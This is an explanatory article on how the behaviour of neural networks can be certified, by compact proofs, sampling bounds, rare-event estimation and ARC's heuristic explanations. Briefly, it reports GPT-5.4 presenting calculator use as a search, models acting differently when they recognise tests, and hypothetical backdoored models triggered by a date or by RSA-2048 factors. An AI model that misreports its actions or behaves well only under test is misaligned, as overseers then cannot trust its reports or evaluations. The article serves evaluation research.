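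Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 16,777,216 (64^4) possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and on average the networks are right on 99.92 percent of them. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and also tested the approach on 604 networks trained with other numbers of inputs.

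Each proof gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs, so it certifies that the network approximately matches the description "outputs the largest number". Unlike a bound from random tests, this bound can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

A proof has two parts. The first is a theorem stating that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this type, never gives a result above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for the particular network. The second part is much longer, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If they have misunderstood the network, the calculation may give a uselessly low lower bound on accuracy, but the bound is still true.

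They studied the weights and found that the networks work simply. The attention mechanism determines how much each input number contributes to the output, and it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive, so it usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shortcut uses this structure to reduce the number of inputs to check. Gross and colleagues proved that a network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, ways to choose these, and the proof uses the worst case for their order. They call this the cubic proof because the computation needed grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Shorter proofs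 cover only two numbers at a time and use the worst case for the third.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with attention and the direct path both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
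| Attention and the direct path bounded without multiplying out their matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

(The direct path is the part of the network that bypasses attention. The operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two, which hides small differences.)

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. But it cannot rule out an error on about 787,000 inputs, while the average network is wrong on only about 13,000.

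The guarantee a shorter proof gives depends heavily on how the proof groups the calculation. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always zero. If we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −63, which gives a lower bound of −63 on the total. This bound is too low because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 63 in the second. Grouping the terms that depend on y before taking the minimum gives the correct value of zero. When Gross and colleagues left out a version of this step from the proof that considers two numbers at a time, its average guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

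A more serious problem is that small errors accumulate. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and it is close to a simple pattern in which a number's score depends only on its size. The table's main component is about 620 times larger than the next, so replacing the whole table with this pattern causes only a small error. To shorten the proof, we would like to simplify each matrix separately and never calculate their product. But then we need a limit on the combined error, and without a reason why the separate errors should cancel, we have to assume that they all push the result in the same harmful direction. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

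If 10,000 errors of +0.01 or −0.01 have independent, random signs, their total is typically around 1 in size. A proof that cannot rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can enlarge the worst case again, even if the actual errors stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their work, has responded by looking for estimates that don't have to assume the worst case.

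Compact proofs can also test how good an explanation of a network is. When proofs replaced the attention table with the simple pattern, the guarantees were tighter for networks whose tables were closer to it, though the proofs were equally long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider this a promising way to choose between explanations. They cite a case, noted by Wu and colleagues (2024), in which two research teams published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same network. Turning each explanation into a proof would show how much of the network's accuracy it can account for. Wu and colleagues wrote such a proof for networks trained on the same task, combining elements of a mathematical group, but these networks are also small, with one hidden layer.

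Work on larger models proves narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about how a model handles one input still hold for slightly altered versions of that input. The method works on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, about 15,000 times as many as the networks that find the largest number. It takes about a second per sample for the first layer. But the proofs concern attention within single layers, near five sample inputs, and give no upper limit on how often GPT-2's output differs from a description.

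## What can a sample of outputs certify?

A verifier who cannot prove how often a large model departs from a description can still run both on randomly drawn inputs and compare the answers. The comparison gives an upper limit on the mismatch rate, with a small chance that the limit is wrong. The number of tests depends on the limit the verifier wants, not on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so sampling works on systems far too large for exact verifiers.

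### Descriptions fixed before the test

Suppose a description and a system disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. One random input then produces a match with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent inputs all produce matches with probability below

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/m. So if all m inputs match, the verifier can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the mismatch rate is at most ε.

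At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so about 3,000 matches give a limit of 0.001. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a rate below 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. These numbers are the same whether the screening program has 20 questions or 200.

This verifier accepts a bad description up to 5 percent of the time, so she is not sound in the strict sense. A pass also does not mean that the description is 95 percent likely to be good. Suppose developers submit 1,000 descriptions, of which 10 match perfectly and 990 have mismatch rates just above 0.001. She will accept the 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones.

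*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to eight suites of prompts that test models for harmful outputs. If a model responds harmfully to 0.1 percent of such prompts, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73 percent chance of producing no harmful response. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts, so even a clean result cannot rule out a rate of about 0.14 percent. Kaur does not dismiss the suites, because a few hundred prompts are enough to detect harms that occur 1 percent of the time.

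### Descriptions chosen after seeing the sample

The calculation assumes that the sample did not influence the description. Researchers often collect outputs first and then look for a short rule that fits them, which breaks this assumption. For example, a developer with 1,000 past applications could write a program that stores the recorded decisions and refuses everyone else. The program would match the whole record but be wrong on about a quarter of all answer sheets.

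The remedy is to count the descriptions the developer could have chosen. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of at most k bits. Each one with a mismatch rate above ε matches all m inputs with probability at most e^(−εm), so the chance that any of them does is at most 2^(k+1)·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Goldberg and colleagues give this proof of a 1987 theorem, which they present as a form of Occam's razor. A simple explanation that fits the data is less likely to fit by accident, because there are few simple explanations. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that if too many bits are available to describe hypotheses, some will fit the data by chance.

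The table gives the approximate number of matches needed for 95 percent confidence.

| Limit on the mismatch rate | Description fixed in advance | Description of up to 400 bits, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 2,800 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 28,100 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 281,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 281 million |

The program that stores 1,000 decisions needs at least 20 bits for each sheet, or 20,000 bits. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the formula would require nearly 14 million matches, so the program's 1,000 matches are no evidence that it works on other sheets.

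The k in the formula is the length of the description the developer has written, which anyone can count. A shorter description may exist, but the verifier doesn't need to find it or prove that there is none. If someone finds one later, her limit is still valid, only looser than necessary. Chaitin's theorem therefore doesn't prevent her from certifying an approximate match.

The same substitution works for whole networks. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) starts from a formula that halves the weight a network receives in advance for each extra bit of its Kolmogorov complexity (K). Because K is unknown, the calculation uses the length of the compressed network instead, and better compression gives a tighter limit. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* shows that a sample count based on written length can be too high when the format is wasteful. If a 4,000-bit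 rule shrinks to 400 bits in a standard compressed format, the verifier can calculate the sample count from 400 bits.

But she must fix the format before anyone sees the sample. Otherwise the developer could invent a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the whole list of 1,000 stored decisions.

Collecting new data is usually easier. The developer can choose a description using the old record and then test it on 3,000 fresh inputs, so the simpler calculation applies again. The correction for length matters most when nobody can run the system again and only its logs remain.

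### Rare exceptions

A test of 3,000 random sheets has about a 0.3 percent chance of including the one exception to the twelve-yes rule. The verifier needs about 3.1 million draws to have a 95 percent chance of drawing that sheet. This is about three times the number of sheets, because random draws repeat some sheets and miss others. Even if she never draws the same sheet twice, she has to test 95 percent of them, so sampling saves almost no work when a single exception matters.

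Mismatches can also be rare overall but common within a particular group. A limit of 0.1 percent permits wrong decisions on 1,048 sheets. Any particular combination of answers to the first ten questions appears on 1,024 sheets, so the program could wrongly decide every applicant who gave one such combination and still be within the limit. If that group matters, the verifier should draw a separate sample from it.

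### Systems with random outputs

If the verifier cannot see the random numbers a chatbot uses, she can only check whether its replies occur with the probabilities that the description states. The usual measure of disagreement is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the actual and stated probabilities of any set of replies.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, determined, up to a constant factor, how many samples it takes to tell the described distribution from one at distance ε or more. For N possible outputs and a fixed level of confidence, the number is on the order of √N/ε², which is about 100,000 when N = 2^20 and ε = 0.1. They also showed that greater confidence requires fewer extra samples than people had thought. When N is large, cutting the chance of error from one in ten to one in a million takes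 about 2.4 times as many samples, while repeating the test would take six times as many.

The square root comes from counting repeats. Suppose all 2^20 outputs are equally likely according to the description, but the system's outputs are actually spread evenly over only half of them. Among 5,000 samples there are about 12.5 million pairs, so the verifier should expect about 12 pairs of identical outputs if the description is true, but about 24 from this system. With only a few hundred samples there would probably be no repeats in either case, and she could not tell the difference. For distributions at a distance of 0.1, the number of repeats may differ by only 4 percent, so she needs many more samples.

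These figures are for the hardest distributions, and a description that puts nearly all the probability on a few outputs is easier to test. But N grows quickly with the length of a text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a test of whether a language model's outputs follow a weighted automaton, a compact machine that assigns probabilities to strings. The required sample grows with the square root of the number of strings up to a cut-off length, and also with a term nearly proportional to that number. For ten-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000, the square root alone is about 3 × 10^23. The sample needed to test a claim about one yes/no feature of a reply, such as whether it contains a forbidden word, does not depend on the number of possible texts. If the claim is that the word never appears, 3,000 replies without it again give an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the rate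 of replies that contain it.

Customers who pay for a particular model face a version of the same task, with a trusted copy of that model as the description. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider who makes substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests, chosen at random, to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated an existing test on smaller models whose weights the provider had rounded to save money. The test detected the change less than 20 percent of the time, and often only about 5 percent, which was the false alarm rate it was set to allow. Honest providers were also hard to verify, because different software running the same model can produce noticeably different outputs.

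### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the verifier draws inputs independently from the distribution that matters. In practice she usually has past inputs, and users may behave differently once a new system is available. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well tests on past inputs predict behaviour after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers repeated the count on real traffic after release.

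OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted the rates of misbehaviours with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among the misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts on the categories both covered. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed.

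GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This was their worst forecast for the model. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimated that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A confidence calculation would not have revealed this problem, because it covers only chance variation in the sample. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger sample cannot correct for that.

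Reusing a test causes a different problem. If a developer submits 20 bad descriptions in turn and the verifier tests them all on the same 3,000 inputs, the chance that at least one passes may be far above 5 percent. She can restore her confidence level by dividing δ by 20, which doubles the required sample to about 6,000. This works if the developer learns only that each attempt failed. If she reveals which inputs caused the failures, he can patch those cases, and she needs fresh inputs or the correction for length.

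Stopping a test as soon as the results look good also invalidates the simple calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit on the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. This limit stays valid however often the developer checks the results. For a description with a list of known exceptions, this would be the probability of meeting a kind of exception missing from the list.

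I. J. Good's 1953 estimate of this probability is the share of sessions whose failure type has occurred exactly once. If 12 failure types have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, about 1.2 percent of future sessions should show a new type. Li and colleagues instead imagine a gambler who bets before each session that no new type will appear, at odds that would be fair if new types appeared at some rate u. If the true rate were u or higher, the gambler could not expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is below u. On records of real coding sessions, their upper limit on the rate was tighter than one based on Good's estimate, even when the Good-based limit only had to hold for a single look at the data.

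The most serious failure occurs when somebody chooses inputs to cause a mismatch. A rate measured on ordinary inputs is then of little use, and the attacker may not need much skill. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would receive them. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15 percent.

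### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

Developers want to know about failures that occur once in a million uses, but simulating a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of showing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Recent methods therefore extract more information from each sample than whether the failure occurred.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability, however small, that each test prompt produces a given behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it does so again with each further tenfold increase in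 prompts, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7 percent.

Such forecasts have been tested on Claude models from 2024, mostly using the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful sentence. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

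Rare outputs can also come from an ordinary prompt if users repeat it often enough. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always produced its most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of replies needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Testers alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply has probability 10^(−6) in the original model and 10^(−2) in the altered one, each occurrence in the sample counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. In one study, researchers could estimate probabilities of around 10^(−4) with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than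 with direct sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to make the event more likely. They tested the method on events with known probabilities as low as 10^(−9). On GPT-2, for events rarer than 10^(−7), 95 percent of repeated estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each estimate used 128 samples after training. They tested only two small models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters.

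*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages when a model's weights are secret. The first stage finds the prompts that produce, for example, the most extreme tenth of replies. The next searches near those prompts for the most extreme tenth of that tenth. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. They warn against treating these estimates as rates in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

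None of these estimates is an upper limit with a stated confidence. Importance sampling, for instance, can badly underestimate a probability if the altered model rarely produces some of the replies that count as the event. The samples may then agree closely, with no sign that those replies are underrepresented.

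## Can estimates replace proofs when a network is too large to verify?

Compact proofs guarantee very little for networks with many layers, and random tests miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate from a network's weights how often it will fail. A verifier who relies on such an estimate is not sound, but she may learn something about failures that she could neither rule out by proof nor find by testing.

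### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the failure of proofs to chance interactions between the parts of a network. A proof must allow for the worst case in each interaction unless it can show that the interactions follow no harmful pattern, and a lack of pattern is hard to prove even in pure mathematics. For example, the digits of π look random, so a tenth of them should be zeros, but proving this seemed out of reach when ARC gave the example.

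A *heuristic explanation* gives a best guess about a calculation by treating its parts as unrelated until somebody points out a relation. For example, the best guess is that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros. That guess changes if somebody finds a pattern in the digits, whereas a valid proof stays valid regardless of later discoveries.

Suppose the screening program gives a wrong answer when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on 1 sheet in 1,024. The verifier knows of no relation between them, so she multiplies the probabilities and expects about one wrong answer among the 1,048,576 sheets. She then notices that both conditions depend on the same ten questions and always hold together, so the program is wrong on 1,024 sheets. Her first estimate was about a thousand times too low, and she could not have told that from the calculation alone.

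Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If one unit in an image network detects curves and passes a strong signal to a later unit, they conclude that the later unit responds to curves too. They assume that no other unit cancels the signal unless they find one that does, whereas a proof would have to rule out that possibility.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how much an explanation accounts for by adding up two quantities in bits:

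total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The explanation's length is one bit for each yes/no fact it uses that could just as easily have been otherwise. The remaining surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the behaviour would occur by chance, given those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. It has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates that reads all eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

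With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each TRUE falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits across all 256.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In each of the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. These facts take 15 bits to state and show that the two halves start from opposite values.

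Two corresponding gates preserve this opposition if one is AND and the other is OR. If both are the same kind, the relation disappears on average. We have not yet checked which gates are which, so we expect the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.125. Both inputs of the final gate are then FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 0.219, and the chance of TRUE rises to about 0.781. The extra facts add nearly as much to the total as they save.

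Finally, we notice that each of the seven pairs of gates has one AND and one OR. This observation takes seven bits and shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of two opposite values is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| Facts used | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
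| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 78.1% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof. The estimates of 75 and 78.1 percent were reasonable on the facts used, but wrong.

ARC judges whether an explanation with a lower total might exist by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made a negated copy of it and joined the two with an OR gate. This took about as much selection as the explanation's 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a lower total. The comparison requires knowing how somebody made the circuit. Otherwise, failing to find a lower total doesn't prove that none exists, just as failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that there isn't one.

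The sum looks like the total length of a two-part code. Choosing the description that minimises this total is called *minimum description length*. When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs, ARC replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. For the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and measures how well we understand its behaviour. Here "always TRUE" is the short description, and the 23-bit explanation is the reason to believe that it matches the circuit. ARC also conceded that the accounting remains partly informal, since the number of bits depends on which other circuits one thinks might have occurred.

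### Competing with random tests

ARC produced a heuristic explanation for one of the small transformers that Gross and colleagues had studied. The resulting estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the lower bounds that Gross and colleagues had proved. But a few thousand random tests would also have given a close estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) therefore sets the stricter goal of calculating an estimate from the weights that is at least as accurate as random tests using the same amount of computation.

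The potential gain is largest for rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be too rare to appear in tests and then become common when circumstances change. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10^18 random runs to see one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

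ARC calls its estimates *mechanistic*. The term has no formal definition, but the main requirement is that the estimates never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Without any information about the structure of the screening program, the estimated mismatch rate might start at 50 percent. After 3,000 different sheets that all match, it would fall only to 49.9 percent, because each test gives the result for just one sheet. A sampling calculation would instead give an upper limit of about 0.1 percent. ARC accepts this disadvantage because training may have produced a model that behaves well only in tests. It expects that 3,000 matches in a row have a structural cause, and that an estimator given this cause will no longer need the tests.

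The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this works in general. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network whose input has two parts, c and x. We want its average output over x for a given c. The estimator G receives the weights, c, and an explanation whose length is at most proportional to that of the weights. In about the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, it should achieve

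E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the average squared error of 1/ε² random tests. Varying c prevents a trivial solution, since for a single fixed question the explanation could simply contain the answer.

One ARC researcher's 2026 account of the agenda gives the current average-case form: for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random instances of that architecture. A network with random weights should need no explanation, because it has no learned structure to describe. For a trained network, ARC hopes to find one explanation, roughly as long as the weights, that helps with typical questions about the network. ARC does not expect these explanations to be readable by people, so they would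 not replace short descriptions. They might still help a verifier estimate how often a system departs from such a description.

### Results for untrained networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one class of untrained networks. Each layer has n units, every unit receives a signal from every unit in the previous layer, and the weights are random. The inputs follow a normal distribution.

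In a wide network of this kind, each unit sums many small contributions, so its total is also close to normally distributed. If the total has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a ReLU unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by random testing, instead of using the formula, would take about 3,400 inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

The algorithm applies such formulas layer by layer, starting with the distribution of the inputs. It calculates the means and covariances of the first layer's outputs, then uses them to calculate those of the next layer. Because the distributions are not exactly normal, it can also track higher-order *cumulants*, numbers that measure how a distribution departs from a normal one. When it tracks cumulants up to order K, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

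For a fixed number of layers, random tests take time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial units, and Wu and colleagues ran experiments on ReLU networks. At a width of 256, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as random tests with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than random tests. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the methods often take longer to run than random tests.

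The results for rare events are more striking. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 in a million, the mechanistic estimate was typically off by less than 30 percent of the true probability. The estimate remained better than the alternatives until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

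ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from May 2026, covers averages of products of many random factors, such as the share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In that example, each factor is 1 if an assignment meets one condition of the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the product is 1 only when the assignment meets every condition. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matched or beat sampling for random formulas and for the region where random half-spaces overlap (a half-space is everything on one side of a plane). It did less well on the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign.

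Deep networks remain difficult to estimate, even when they are untrained. ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to improve the estimates, initially for networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a harder round starting on 18 June, with 32 layers and total prizes of more than $150,000.

### Trained networks

None of these results applies to a trained network. The algorithm saves time by dropping high-order cumulants, which are small when the weights are random. Training can make particular ones large, and the algorithm must then identify which to keep. ARC compares the work to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The missing inductive step is a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights.

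ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how far this is from working. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters is wrong about once in 13,000 cases, and ARC derived nearly this error rate from the weights with a handful of operations. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches how much selection training applied. ARC also more or less understands a 32-parameter network for lists of three.

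The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units approximately compute. Using the same idea, they built a larger network by hand that was 99 percent accurate. But they could not use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as random tests do.

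*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformer language models. One was importance sampling, combined with a search for inputs that produce the rare output. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Only the second method drew on ARC's approach, and it did worse, according to *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025).

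### Hidden structure

An undiscovered pattern can make an estimate badly wrong, as with the two conditions in the screening program. The theorems for random networks do not rule this out, because they bound only the average error over random weights, and someone who chooses the weights can pick ones that make the error large.

ARC replies that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one exists that accounts for the failure. This "no-coincidence principle" is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the verifier may be unable to find the better argument. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. ARC accepts that examining finished weights would be hopeless if somebody had scrambled them this way, so it plans to watch the training process and record each piece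 of structure as it forms.

This helps a developer more than an outside verifier. ARC does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. The explanation can state that this happened, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would multiply the running time by the length of the weights. A regulator would therefore have to trust the developer's explanation or have watched the training herself.

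A correct estimate can also be useless. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number. Any distribution of inputs a tester could write down in advance would give those factors an extremely small probability. The estimated chance of misbehaviour would correctly be close to zero, so training the AI to reduce it would have almost no effect. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but knows of no proposed solution.

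### Facts learned from data

Some of what a network does can't be explained from the network alone. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi points out that a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data. An explanation of the model has to assume this fact. But if it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, it would reveal nothing about hidden misbehaviour. Matolcsi saw no clear way to distinguish the two kinds of assumption. He also worried that a search for explanations might involve rediscovering gravity before finding anything relevant to safety, because a model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them.

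In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its position had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing against another program. Only facts about outside data may be left unexplained, preferably simple ones such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The claim "this model always behaves well" would be a poor candidate, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The search for explanations would also no longer involve deciding which behaviours deserve one, because it would record all the structure the model learns.

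An estimate still depends on how often different inputs occur in practice. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, they occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The model's weights may not be enough to determine which rate is right.

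ARC is willing to learn such frequencies from samples, since training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers but has not shaped the outside world that way. The account of its agenda makes an exception for data that somebody may have tampered with. It also says ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of the problem.

### ARC's current bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says the plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

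If both bets succeed, ARC would build an explanation while a model trains, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model to lower that estimate. This would also require a precise definition of catastrophic behaviour, and ARC has done little recent work on that. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

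## Does a time limit on programs make description length computable in practice?

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because some short programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. If we count only programs that finish within a time limit, description length becomes computable, because a computer can run every candidate up to the limit. But running all the candidates takes far too long for most descriptions, and if modern cryptography is secure, no efficient method gives the right answer in every case.

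### Length and running time

The *time-bounded complexity* K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Somebody has to choose t in advance. Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt(x), that charges for time instead of limiting it. A program M that outputs x in t steps costs

|M| + log₂ t

bits, with the logarithm rounded up, and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that outputs x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

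Suppose only two programs output x. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, and the other is 110 bits long and takes 2^5 steps.

| Measure | 100-bit program, 1,048,576 steps | 110-bit program, 32 steps | Complexity of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (no time limit) | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| K^t with t = 1,000 | Too slow | 110 | 110 |
| K^t with t = 2,000,000 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Kt | 120 | 115 | 115 |

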